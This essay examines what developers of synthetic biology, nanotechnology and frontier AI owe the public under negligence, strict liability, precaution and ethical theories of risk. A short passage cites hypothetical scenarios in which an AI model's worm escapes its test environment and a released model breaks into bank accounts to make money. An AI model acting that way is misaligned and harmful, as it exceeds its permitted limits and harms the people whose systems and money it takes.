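# What developers of synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI owe the public when their work could cause mass harm

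## What do negligence, strict liability and precaution each require?

In synthetic biology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, a small group of people can make something that affects millions of others who never agreed to it. Most of this work is useful or harmless, but some of it could cause mass harm, which means death, injury or loss to a large population from one event or cause. The chance of such harm is usually small and hard to estimate. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners disagree about what developers owe the public. The usual standard, in law and in much of everyday morality, is reasonable care, which means taking the precautions a sensible person would take in the same situation, given how likely and how serious the harm is. Critics think this is too little when there could be millions of victims. Defenders reply that reasonable care already requires more as the danger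 grows, or that requiring anything beyond it would do society more harm than good.

Most of the terms in this dispute come from tort law, the branch of private law that lets an injured person sue whoever injured them. Judges made most of that law case by case in England, the United States and other common-law countries, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains.

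### What mass harm would consist in

Synthetic biology is the design and construction of biological parts and organisms, such as bacteria that make a drug. Mass harm from it would most likely be an epidemic caused by a contagious microbe that a laboratory had altered or rebuilt. The microbe could escape by accident, or someone could release it on purpose. Even a small mistake could cause an epidemic, because one infected worker can be enough to start it.

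Nanotechnology can mean materials already in use or self-copying machines that nobody has built. The materials have features up to about 100 billionths of a metre across, and include the fine particles in some sunscreens and coatings. Harm from them would resemble harm from asbestos, with many people breathing in or absorbing a substance for years before anyone established that it made them ill. The engineer Eric Drexler, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), imagined microscopic machines that could copy themselves and might overrun the living world if they got loose. Fears about such machines are not evidence about the risks of existing materials.

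Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, sketch three ways they could cause large-scale damage. In the first, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and spreads to millions of machines. In the second, a user tells a released model to make money and it breaks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a system without decent safeguards and a criminal uses it to build such a worm. The losses in these examples are mostly financial, but the same routes could lead to deaths if the infected machines run hospitals or the criminal wants help with a pathogen. The software examples are plausible because, as Ramakrishnan judges in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026),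 models have arguably overtaken all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

Misuse is a particular worry with dual-use research, which is meant to do good but produces results that someone could also use to do serious harm. For example, a study of how a virus adapts to a new host may help both a vaccine programme and an attacker. The researcher may injure nobody directly, because any harm would depend on another person's decision to misuse the results.

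### Negligence and recklessness

In law, negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that results in harm to others. A person who sues for it must prove duty, breach, causation and damage, as Justice Alexander of Maine's highest court set out in *Dyer v. Maine Drilling & Blasting* (2009), a case in H2O's online casebook chapter *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*.

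Duty is rarely hard to establish in cases of physical injury. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, a person or company by default owes reasonable care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract. Breach means falling short of that care. Causation means that the shortfall led to the injury, which the injured person must show is more probable than not. Damage means an actual loss, so a laboratory that skips its filter checks for a year without causing any loss is not liable in negligence.

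To decide what counts as reasonable care, American judges often turn to the Restatements, summaries of the common law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. A Restatement does not bind a court until the court adopts it. Section 3 of the Third Restatement, quoted in H2O's *Breach of Duty*, lists three primary factors: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would reduce the risk.

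The same factors appear as algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit federal appeal about a barge in New York harbour. In January 1944 a tug's crew checked and re-tied the lines of a row of barges, but the row broke loose. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in her, and she sank with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours.

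Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner shared the blame. Call the probability of the accident P, Hand wrote, the resulting injury L and the burden of adequate precautions B. The owner is at fault for omitting a precaution if

B < P × L.

Hand assigned no numbers to the letters in his formula and reasoned from the circumstances instead. The January days were short, the wartime harbour was crowded, and tugs were constantly moving barges about, so there was a fair chance that someone would do it badly. The court concluded that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours, and it made the owner bear a third of the loss from the sinking. It did not decide whether someone also had to be aboard at night, since a barge "must not be the bargee's prison".

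Suppose a shop's front step is icy. The chance that a customer falls that morning is 1 in 1,000, and a fall costs the customer $30,000 on average, so the expected harm (probability times size) is $30. Grit costs $10 a morning and cuts the chance of a fall to 1 in 5,000, which lowers the expected harm to $6. A shopkeeper who doesn't grit the step is negligent, because $10 of grit prevents $24 of expected harm. A heated step would remove the last $6 but costs $60 a morning, so the shopkeeper may do without it. The calculation uses the *reduction* in probability, which is how Shavell (2018) reads Hand's P in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*. The remaining $6 is residual risk, the risk left after all reasonable precautions. Because the shopkeeper took reasonable care, a customer who slips on the gritted step bears the loss.

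Recklessness is a graver fault than negligence because the reckless person knows about the danger. Under the Third Restatement's definition, a person is reckless if they know of a risk, or know facts that would make it obvious, and fail to take a precaution that is so small a burden compared with the risk that the failure shows indifference. A shopkeeper who forgets to spread grit on an icy step is negligent, but one who leaves the bag unopened after watching two customers fall that morning is reckless. The distinction matters in law because American courts can add punitive damages to compensation when conduct is especially bad, a practice the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as very rare elsewhere, and because some reckless acts are crimes that would not be if they were merely careless.

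### Strict liability, from a reservoir to the Restatements

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm you cause even if you took every reasonable care. Its modern history starts with *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the House of Lords decided in 1868. Two mill owners, John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks, had a reservoir built over old mine shafts filled with soil and rubbish. When the reservoir filled, water broke through the shafts and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. The engineer and contractor had been careless. The mill owners had to pay even though they had taken no part in the work and knew of no weakness in the ground.

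The Lords approved the rule Justice Blackburn had stated in the court below, that a person who brings onto land something likely to do harm if it escapes keeps it there "at his peril". Lord Cairns limited this to "non-natural" uses of land, and Lord Cranworth added that the owner is liable for the damage "however careful he may have been". Blackburn allowed excuses, such as an escape caused by the victim's own default or an act of God. English judges have since narrowed the rule. It now requires foreseeable harm and an extraordinary use of land, according to *Insurance between neighbours*, an article on liability for fire. It does not cover personal injury, so the family of someone who died after a laboratory leak would need another claim.

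In the United States, the typical case for the doctrine is blasting. The company in *Dyer* set off more than 100 explosions for a bridge project, the nearest about 100 feet from a family's house, and the family found that the basement floor had sunk by as much as three inches. Six blasts slightly exceeded federal vibration guidelines, but the family's expert testified that even blasts within the guidelines could damage a house on loose fill. This persuaded the majority that negligence was the wrong test. They reasoned that if care cannot remove the danger, those who profit from the blasting should bear its cost, "rather than … an unfortunate neighbor". The family still had to prove that the blasting did the damage. Chief Justice Saufley, dissenting on this point, objected that businesses and insurers had relied on the negligence rule for over fifty years, and that the court had no evidence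 that a change was needed or of how it would affect costs and jobs.

The majority adopted the Second Restatement (1977), under which anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity pays for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous. Section 520, in the text that H2O reprints, gives courts six factors to weigh:

- how high the risk of some harm is;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
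- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is from common usage;
- how badly the activity suits the place;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

Section 20 of the Third Restatement replaces the weighing with two conditions, and a court must find both. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be "one of common usage". Value to the community is no longer a factor, so a very useful activity can qualify. Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, a teaching handout, describes a farmer who burns off straw with every proper precaution, although about one in ten such fires still escapes and does substantial damage. That seems to meet the first condition, while the second would depend on how common such burning is in the district.

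The exemption for "common usage" is wide. An activity is common if a large fraction of the community does it, as with driving, or if it is pervasive there, so a single gas company can qualify because its pipes run everywhere. Courts have also treated dams, petroleum storage and the transport of hazardous substances as common, though not always consistently. Shavell thinks the condition is a mistake, because an activity is no less dangerous when more people do it, and reports finding nothing like it in other countries. French courts apply strict liability to harm from almost any object under a person's control, and their leading decision, from 1930, concerned a delivery truck. Germany leaves strict liability almost entirely to its legislature. American judges have limited strict liability in other ways too. The Illinois Courts' jury instructions cite federal rulings that refused to apply it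 to the manufacture of PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals. Whether frontier AI development would pass either test is disputed.

Strict liability often doesn't make people more careful. The shopkeeper who must pay for every fall still won't install a $60 heated step to avoid $6 of expected payments. But strict liability may change the activity level, meaning whether and how much someone does a risky thing. Suppose opening on an icy morning earns the shop $12 before it buys grit. Under negligence, the shopkeeper spends $10 on grit and opens. Under strict liability, the shopkeeper also expects to pay $6 for falls, so the shop stays shut. Strict liability can also improve kinds of care that courts cannot easily check. In Shavell's example, a construction firm replaces an ageing crane because it will pay for any accident, although a court could not easily have established that it needed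 a new one.

### Rules before harm, liability after it

Negligence and strict liability are both enforced through lawsuits, which normally come after somebody has been hurt. They influence conduct earlier only because people expect to pay damages for harm they cause. Officials can enforce licences, bans and mandatory safety duties against a developer who has injured no one.

Many activities fall under both. In Maine, a blaster needs proof of $500,000 in liability insurance to get a state permit to use explosives, and after *Dyer* may also have to pay for a cracked foundation even without being at fault. The two kinds of rule also affect each other. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts often treat breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence, but that a defendant who obeyed the regulations can usually still be found negligent.

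The timing matters more for mass harm than for cracked foundations. A company cannot pay more than it has, so the threat of damages gives it no further reason to prevent harm that exceeds its assets. Lawyers call this the insolvency problem. Payment also does little for victims who have died. These are reasons to act beforehand, and they lead towards the precautionary principle, a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious danger. Some of these rules are mild and others are very demanding. Negligence requires a developer to take the precautions that are worth their cost, and strict liability requires it to pay for whatever harm follows. A precautionary rule may require the developer to wait, or not to proceed at all.

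### Moral and legal standards

A moral standard is about what a person ought to do and may fairly be blamed for not doing, while a legal standard is about what a court or an official will make that person do or pay. The two overlap heavily, and the phrase "reasonable care" appears in both, but a person can meet either one and fail the other.

Negligence law measures conduct against what a reasonable person would have done, so people can be liable even when they did their best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts the leading English case, in which a farmer heard that a hayrick might catch fire by itself, tried to reduce the danger, made it worse, and burned down a neighbour's cottages. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but still held him liable. Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, wrote in 1881 that a naturally clumsy man's defects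 might earn allowances "in the courts of heaven", but his slips trouble his neighbours just as much. Strict liability goes further. The mill owners in *Rylands* had to pay without any finding that they had personally done wrong.

The law can also impose no liability for conduct that seems seriously wrong. In *Osterlind v. Hill* (1928), a man's rented canoe overturned, and he clung to it and shouted for help for about half an hour before he drowned. According to the complaint, the owner of the boat business heard the shouts and ignored them. Massachusetts's highest court found no legal duty to rescue. Judges have since made exceptions, chiefly for people in special relationships, but the general rule still holds in American law.

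Professional ethics often imposes duties that the law does not. According to BBVA OpenMind, American engineering codes began in the late 1940s to make public safety, health and welfare a paramount responsibility, whereas earlier ideas of the job had centred on loyalty to the company and the client. An engineer who satisfies every regulation but signs off a design they privately believe is unsafe has broken such a code, even if no one could sue.

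## Does reasonable care already become stricter as the possible harm grows?

A serious objection to asking developers for more than reasonable care is that reasonable care already becomes stricter as the danger grows. The Hand formula multiplies the probability of harm by its size, so a harm that is a thousand times larger and just as likely justifies spending a thousand times more on prevention. On this view, engineered pandemics and runaway software need no special standard, because reasonable care against them already requires enormous care.

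Judges have long said much the same without the algebra. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania did so in *Stewart v. Motts* (1995). Stewart was helping at a repair garage and poured gasoline into a car's carburettor while the owner, Motts, worked the ignition. The car backfired, and the explosion severely burned Stewart. A jury found for Motts, and Stewart appealed because the judge had not told the jury that gasoline calls for a "high degree of care". The court held that there is only one standard, reasonable care, and quoted the Second Restatement: "The greater the danger, the greater the care which must be exercised." The same passage requires "the closest attention and the most careful precautions" of people who deal with firearms, explosives, poisonous drugs or high-tension electricity. In an earlier case, a Pennsylvania court had used the phrase "extraordinary care" when a grandfather left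 a loaded pistol in an unlocked drawer and a child found it and shot another child. The *Stewart* court explained that extraordinary care is what reasonable care means for someone with a loaded gun.

In the nineteenth century, when steam railways were injuring many passengers, most American courts required common carriers, the businesses that transport the public, to use the utmost care that human skill and foresight allow, instead of ordinary reasonable care. The New York Court of Appeals dropped that rule in *Bethel v. New York City Transit Authority* (1998), after a bus seat collapsed under a passenger. The court reasoned that a jury can take full account of extreme danger under the ordinary standard. It cited an earlier case in which ordinary "due care" had been enough to hold a utility liable for running high-voltage lines through a residential neighbourhood.

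Judges elsewhere have used strong terms for the care required when the danger is greatest. Lord Macmillan said in *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a Scottish case that the House of Lords decided on appeal, that the care the law requires with loaded firearms amounts "in effect to insurance against risk". The High Court of Australia, which absorbed the *Rylands* rule into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones Property Ltd* (1994), accepted in that case that reasonable care with a dangerous substance might amount "practically to a guarantee of safety".

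The wording may still matter to juries. The New York judges ordered a new trial because the jury had heard the phrase "highest degree of care", and they refused to treat the mistake as harmless. The Pennsylvania judges, by contrast, thought Stewart's wording might have made the issue clearer. The law professor Bryan Choi doubts that a duty of "utmost care" would help with AI. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (2024), he objects that nobody can say what it would add in practice, and that it could turn into strict liability.

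### A billion deaths in the Hand formula

Suppose a project carries a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a billion people, and suppose we value each life at $10 million. The expected loss is

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000 deaths × $10 million = $10 billion a year.

A developer who could remove this risk entirely for less than $10 billion a year would be negligent not to do so. For a precaution that halves the risk, the limit is $5 billion. The leading AI companies could pay this, since, as Ramakrishnan notes, they are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on their next systems, but a university laboratory with a $2 million grant could not. Under the formula, though, lack of money doesn't excuse the laboratory. If its experiment is worth $50 million to society, and no containment it can afford would reduce the risk, the same comparison favours abandoning the experiment.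 Courts seldom go that far, because in negligence suits they usually examine how carefully people did something rather than whether they should have done it at all.

Ramakrishnan applies this reasoning to AI, arguing that releasing a model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own calls for more caution and a stronger justification than releasing one that can only spot weaknesses in simple code. Ramakrishnan sees this as an advantage of a negligence standard, because a court can adjust the care it expects without deciding which abilities count as "abnormally dangerous". The findings of California's 2025 law on frontier AI similarly refer to developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

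The same calculation shows how much risk reasonable care can leave in place. Suppose $4 billion of precautions a year would cut the chance of disaster to one in ten million, and removing the remaining risk would cost another $3 billion. Reasonable care requires the developer to spend the $4 billion, which prevents $9 billion of expected loss, but not the further $3 billion, which would prevent only $1 billion. The remaining risk averages 100 deaths a year and falls on people who never consented to it. The result also depends heavily on the estimated probability of disaster, which for events this rare could easily be wrong by a factor of 100. If the true chance without precautions were one in 10,000, the expected loss would be $1 trillion a year instead of $10 billion.

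The objection is right about the arithmetic, though. A developer owes more care as the possible harm grows, but the test for how much care is reasonable stays the same. Anyone who wants a different standard needs a reason other than the number of possible victims.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The death of one person under a falling crane is as irreversible as mass harm, so irreversibility does not set mass harm apart. But a court can make the builder compensate the crane victim's family, whereas after a billion deaths no defendant could pay and there might be no working court. This is a serious problem for any system that relies on damages. It is less serious for negligence as a standard of conduct, since a precaution can be worth its cost whether or not anyone pays compensation later.

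A developer can't morally defend a risk of killing people by saying that compensation will leave them no worse off. A blasting company that cracks a neighbour's foundation can say this, because it will pay for repairs.

An irreversible decision also leaves no chance to act on later discoveries. For example, when a developer openly releases an AI model, it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone can copy them and strip out the safeguards. Ramakrishnan calls such a release in effect irreversible because the developer can no longer monitor the model or correct flaws it discovers afterwards. A developer can still change or withdraw a model that stays on its own servers.

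Suppose six more months of testing would cost a company $50 million and have a 10% chance of revealing a flaw that would do $2 billion of damage if the model's weights were released openly. Releasing them now carries an expected loss of $200 million, so the company ought to test first. If it instead kept the weights on its own servers, it could withdraw the model once the flaw was discovered, after perhaps $100 million of damage. The expected loss would then be $10 million, which is too little to justify $50 million of testing. The Hand formula can therefore account for irreversibility, provided that whoever applies it counts the lost chance to correct a mistake.

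The loss of trial and error is harder to put into a calculation. Much of what people know about reasonable care comes from accidents. As the New York Court of Appeals recounts, early railways had primitive safety features and injured a great many people, and better technology and close regulation later made public transport at least as safe as private travel. Vessels had broken loose in harbours so often that Hand could write that every vessel will sometimes break from her moorings. Nobody has such a record for engineered pandemics, and compiling one would involve more harm than anyone could accept.

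Developers can learn from smaller failures. *The Ethics of Global Catastrophic Risk from Dual-Use Bioengineering* (Baum and Wilson, 2013) mentions several SARS infections from laboratories in 2003 and the apparent escape of foot-and-mouth virus from a leaky pipe in Britain in 2007. AI companies can also release a system in stages. Ramakrishnan describes how Anthropic gave one powerful model to a limited group, including organisations that run critical infrastructure, before releasing it more broadly. A developer who could take such steps but doesn't may well be careless by the ordinary standard.

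However, small failures can be a poor guide to large ones. We learn little from the escape of a slow-spreading virus about how far a very contagious one would get. Even a conscientious developer may then not know which precautions work, so the problem affects the moral standard as well as the courts.

### Industry custom

Judges deciding what is reasonable often look at what others in the same trade do. A new field may have few settled practices, or bad ones. Learned Hand dealt with bad practice in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York in March 1928 when a gale sank the barges off New Jersey. A working radio would have picked up the weather warnings, but tug owners did not generally supply one. Hand's court held the tugs' owners liable anyway, because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

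Choi reads modern law the same way, so an AI developer can still be liable despite meeting industry standards if the entire industry takes too few precautions. Judges sometimes defer to custom, however. In the barge case, the Second Circuit left open whether harbour custom should determine if an attendant had to stay aboard at night.

The *Hooper* rule works best when a suitable device is already on sale. There may be no device against a new danger, or only an experimental one. Choi says a reasonable developer need not adopt cutting-edge research before practitioners have established it. Experts may also disagree about what works. Choi points out that long efforts to define reasonable software development have produced rival camps and little evidence that any one approach is safer.

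Choi tentatively proposes judging AI developers as courts judge doctors, by the established practice of their profession, including that of minority schools of thought. Obviously unacceptable conduct would still create liability. This standard makes sense in medicine, where a patient can choose another doctor, but it looks too lenient for mass harm. The least cautious school of AI developers could put everyone at risk and then cite its own customs in defence.

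These difficulties are for courts to resolve, but if a developer privately believes that the industry's safeguards are inadequate, competitors' use of the same safeguards is no moral excuse.

### What a developer can foresee

Negligence covers only foreseeable harm, but harm from a new technology can still be foreseeable. According to Choi, a developer need not have foreseen exactly how an injury would happen, as long as it should have foreseen the injury's general nature. A company whose model wrote a computer worm of an entirely new design could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. AI developers have also publicly pledged to reduce the risk of severe misuse, as Ramakrishnan observes, so they would struggle to call such misuse unforeseeable.

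Foreseeability also appears in legislation about catastrophes. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the state's frontier AI law defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of certain outcomes, such as a model contributing to the death or serious injury of 50 or more people.

Some developers will have a better excuse. Ramakrishnan stresses that people can use a general-purpose model in a vast number of ways, and that they may discover the best methods of drawing out its dangerous abilities only after release. Choi thinks the defence is stronger when somebody else has retrained the model so that it behaves very differently. A nanomaterial might likewise injure people through a mechanism that no toxicologist suspected.

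A developer's moral blame for missing a hazard depends heavily on how hard it looked. Nobody can fairly blame a chemist for a hazard that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed, but what counts as reasonable inquiry becomes more demanding as the possible harm grows. If a study has a 1% chance of exposing a $10 billion expected loss in time to prevent it, the study is worth up to $100 million, and a company that refuses to spend $20 million on it is to blame for its own ignorance.

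A court can reach the same result in principle, since the legal question is what the developer should have foreseen. In practice, Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage companies from investigating and disclosing new risks, presumably because a worrying internal report can become evidence against them. The moral duty to investigate is therefore stronger than the duty lawsuits can enforce.

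### Rare disasters in court

Judges and juries might also be bad at weighing one chance in a million against a billion deaths. They have had little practice, and even Hand put no figures on a common harbour accident. They also judge a disaster after it has happened, when it no longer seems unlikely. In an experiment published in 1995, Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked one group whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and asked another group to judge the city after a flood. Three-quarters of the first group thought a flood was too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of the second group thought the city had been negligent in not taking the precaution.

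This is weak support for a stricter standard. That kind of hindsight would make juries harsher towards developers, but the experiment involved an ordinary flood, with odds much higher than one in a million.

Nobody can sue for negligence until the harm has happened, so a jury will probably never hear the case. If the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million each year, the chance of one within a century is about one in 10,000. A developer could take no precautions for a hundred years and almost certainly never face a negligence suit. If the catastrophe did happen, the damages would far exceed the developer's assets.

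This gives officials a reason to check precautions in advance, though it doesn't change what the developer ought to do. Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI, concludes that liability after the event is not enough on its own and that advance regulation is urgently needed.

### A larger loss or a new ethics?

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought the problem extended beyond the courts to ethics itself. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (published in German in 1979 and in English in 1984), he argued that modern technology has changed the nature of human action so much that inherited ethics no longer fits it. Older moral rules, as he saw them, governed dealings between people who lived at the same time and near one another, and an ordinary person of good will knew enough to follow them. In his view, technology now has effects that spread across the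 globe, build up over generations and often cannot be reversed, and our power to act has outgrown our ability to predict the results.

Jonas concluded from this that people have a duty to find out the remote effects of what they do. He also concluded that when forecasts about the gravest matters conflict, people should give more weight to the bad one, and that nobody may gamble with humanity's existence, whatever the possible gain.

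Reasonable care, properly understood, already includes the duty to find out. Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity is stricter than the Hand formula, under which a large enough benefit can always outweigh a small enough chance of extinction. But technology's long reach doesn't establish the ban, because the formula could treat a longer reach as just a larger loss. Jonas also needs the premise that humanity's continued existence has a worth that other goods cannot offset. Someone who accepts this premise has a moral reason for a stricter standard, but a narrow one, since most mass harm would fall well short of extinction. It is also unclear what the ban requires when refusing to act carries a risk of extinction too.

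Baum and Wilson reach a strong conclusion without a new ethical theory. They reason mainly as consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, and they value every life equally, regardless of place or time. Life on Earth could last about five billion more years, so the loss from a catastrophe that permanently destroyed civilisation would far exceed the lives of the people it killed. Including that loss increases L in Hand's formula. Counting nine lost future lives for every death would raise the $10 billion in the earlier example to $100 billion. No tort court would count them, since people who never come to exist cannot sue.

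Baum and Wilson conclude that everyone in bioengineering, including funders and institutions, should make preventing a global catastrophe their top priority. They admit that some ethical views disagree. A person who cares only about reducing suffering might prefer an empty world, but Baum and Wilson reject this view because they doubt that we would choose to die now, and give up a good life, to avoid a brief moment of pain. Someone who values only ecosystems might not mind a pandemic that killed only humans, but Baum and Wilson reply that, in the long run, presumably only humans could carry life beyond Earth. Their conclusion also doesn't depend on valuing all times equally, because someone who gives less weight to later lives can still care a great deal about a catastrophe that might come soon.

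"Top priority" is hard to apply to a bioengineer who makes insulin and has almost no influence on global risk, or to work that might lower the risk. Baum and Wilson discuss the scientists who altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people with reported infections. The researchers defended the project as a way to help stop a similar strain that might arise naturally. Supporters and critics of the project can both appeal to a rule of giving priority to preventing catastrophe, so the rule doesn't settle whether the researchers should have gone ahead.

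Baum and Wilson do make one proposal that would do more than increase L. They suggest that, under a precautionary treaty, scientists might develop dangerous pathogens only once they could show that the chance of escape was satisfactorily small. The scientist would then have to prove safety before starting, whereas in a negligence suit the injured person has to prove carelessness after the harm. No increase in L would make that change. Morally, too, a researcher who has no idea how likely an escape is should not proceed as though the chance were negligible.

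## When is it wrong to expose whole populations to a small risk of death?

In a hypothetical case, Project A has one chance in a million of killing all eight billion people alive, while Project B will certainly kill 8,000 of them, chosen at random and impossible to identify beforehand. Both projects cause 8,000 deaths on average, and each gives every person a one-in-a-million risk of dying. The Hand formula gives the same answer for both, so anyone who thinks they differ morally needs a reason that the formula leaves out. Real developers seldom know their probabilities this well, but fixing the figures makes it easier to see where moral theories differ about scale.

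### Counting expected deaths

Someone who judges risks only by expected value will be indifferent between A and B, and will accept either if the benefits are large enough. At the earlier figure of $10 million a life, the expected loss from each project is $80 billion, so a cure worth $100 billion would justify B's 8,000 deaths.

The usual argument for judging this way is that it saves the most lives in the long run. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, accepts that argument for things like seat belts. If making belts compulsory cuts the expected deaths in a region from 400 a year to 300, about 100 fewer people will actually die each year, because chance evens out over many accidents. Very rare events don't even out in this way. A thousand projects like B would kill eight million people. A thousand like A would have about one chance in 1,000 of killing everyone, and would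 otherwise kill nobody. The long-run argument therefore doesn't support treating A and B alike, although someone could still hold that they are equally bad.

Hansson also objects that expected value doesn't account for who bears the risk. Suppose gas is leaking in a factory. A repairman who goes in has a 90% chance of dying, while venting the gas would give each of 10,000 neighbours a one in 1,000 chance of dying, or ten expected deaths. Minimising expected deaths means sending in the repairman, but Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse to send him because it would be unfair to him. The objection doesn't apply to A or B, which endanger everyone equally, but it does apply to a laboratory whose neighbours bear most of the danger.

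Others think a very large loss deserves extra weight. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with 200 certain deaths. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because losing about two-thirds of the American population would harm society far more than a million times as much as losing 200 people. That is plausible if the survivors also lose their hospitals, food supply and government. But project A leaves no survivors, so this argument makes A worse than B only if the loss of later generations counts too.

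### A right not to be put at risk

Many people who reject adding up lives base their view on rights. If everyone has a right not to be killed, B will violate the rights of 8,000 people, and benefits to others can't make up for that. A is harder to judge, because it will almost certainly kill nobody. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of such a harm still violates a person's rights. If any chance does, nobody may drive a car, since every driver slightly raises other people's risk of death.

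One solution is to ignore risks below some limit, but Nozick doubted that a rights theorist could justify one, because rights theories treat stealing even a penny as a violation. A limit on each person's risk also does not depend on how many people are exposed. According to Hansson, the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are one in 100,000 and one in a million. Under the first, both A and B would be acceptable, although B is certain to kill thousands. A developer could also split one large risk across many projects, each below the limit.

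Hansson thinks it is a mistake to judge risks only by their probabilities and outcomes. Drawing on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on imposing risk, Hansson points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that risking one's own life to make a fortune is different from risking someone else's.

### Fair exchange and reciprocal risk

Hansson (2003), in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*, starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but allows other considerations to override it. You may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly qualifies, because the people drivers endanger also depend on deliveries and ambulances, and most can travel by car themselves.

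This test concerns how benefits and risks are shared, and it gives similar results for A and B. If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million risk of death is an expected loss of $10 per person. A project that gave everyone something worth $50 might pass. A project that produced $200 billion for shareholders and customers in rich countries, and nothing for anyone else, would fail, even though its benefits exceed the expected loss of $80 billion worldwide.

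It is hard to decide what counts as the practice. A farmer who never uses an AI model has surely gained from technological progress in general, and if that is the practice, almost any project will qualify. A stricter test would be whether the farmer would do just as well if this project stopped and everyone else's research continued.

Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used a related idea to explain who should pay for accidents. Two pilots flying near each other impose similar risks, so neither owes the other anything for a collision unless one was careless. People on the ground impose no such risk on pilots, so a pilot whose plane falls on a house should pay even if nobody was at fault. Fletcher read *Rylands* the same way. The mill owners' reservoir threatened miners who posed no similar danger to them, and the result would have been different in a district full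 of mills and reservoirs.

Projects A and B both impose non-reciprocal risks, because the people they endanger impose almost no risk in return. This is true of A even though a catastrophe would also kill its developer. Rival laboratories may endanger one another equally, but that doesn't excuse the risks they impose on everyone else.

Fletcher's theory is about compensation, though, and he accepted that a person might have to pay for a risk it was reasonable to take, so the theory can't settle whether a developer should go ahead. Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, doubts that it settles even who should pay, finding no compelling moral basis for it and arguing that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. The first counts against the developers of both A and B, since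 nobody can move out of range. The second depends on how widely the developers share the benefits.

### Justifying a risk to each person

According to contractualism, which the philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed, an act is permissible only if it follows from principles that nobody could reasonably reject. We test principles by comparing the complaints that individuals could make against them, and many small complaints don't add up to a large one. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, recounts Scanlon's example of Jones, who is suffering painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him means interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. We should rescue him however many million viewers are watching, because no viewer loses anything comparable.

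Contractualists disagree about how to apply this to risk. Suppose one known patient would lose a leg if A or B were cancelled, because the project is the only source of her treatment.

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, defends judging complaints before the event, when each person can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk of death. That complaint is less serious than one about certainly losing a leg. Judged by complaints alone, both projects may go ahead, even though project B would kill 8,000 people to save one leg. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, raises the same objection with a lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. If each New Yorker has only a tiny complaint, we should rescue one named Californian instead of the 800. Frick answers that complaints are only part of morality, and that we also have reasons to promote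 people's well-being. Francis replies that if those reasons give the right answer in such cases, it's unclear why we need the complaints as well.

Scanlon originally judged complaints by outcomes. We know that B will kill people, so each eventual victim has a complaint about dying that outweighs the patient's complaint about her leg. A is harder to judge. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, describes a version of this view in which a possible death counts in full, however unlikely it is. That would rule out both A and B, but it would also seem to rule out many vaccination programmes. In an example that Francis discusses, a vaccine protects 100 million children from a serious disease and gives each a one-in-a-million risk of death. Vaccination is in every child's interest beforehand, but some children will almost certainly die of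 it.

Steuwer thinks that contractualists who look at outcomes should discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will be in a position to make it. Under B, someone is certain to die, while under A there is only a one-in-a-million chance that anyone will. A is therefore permissible to save the leg, but B is not. Steuwer sees this as a serious problem for judging by outcomes, because A and B have equal expected losses. A developer could make a project easier to justify by making the disaster rarer and proportionally larger, which seems wrong when the concern is mass harm. Adding up everyone's small complaints would avoid this problem, but then the football fans' complaints might together outweigh Jones's.

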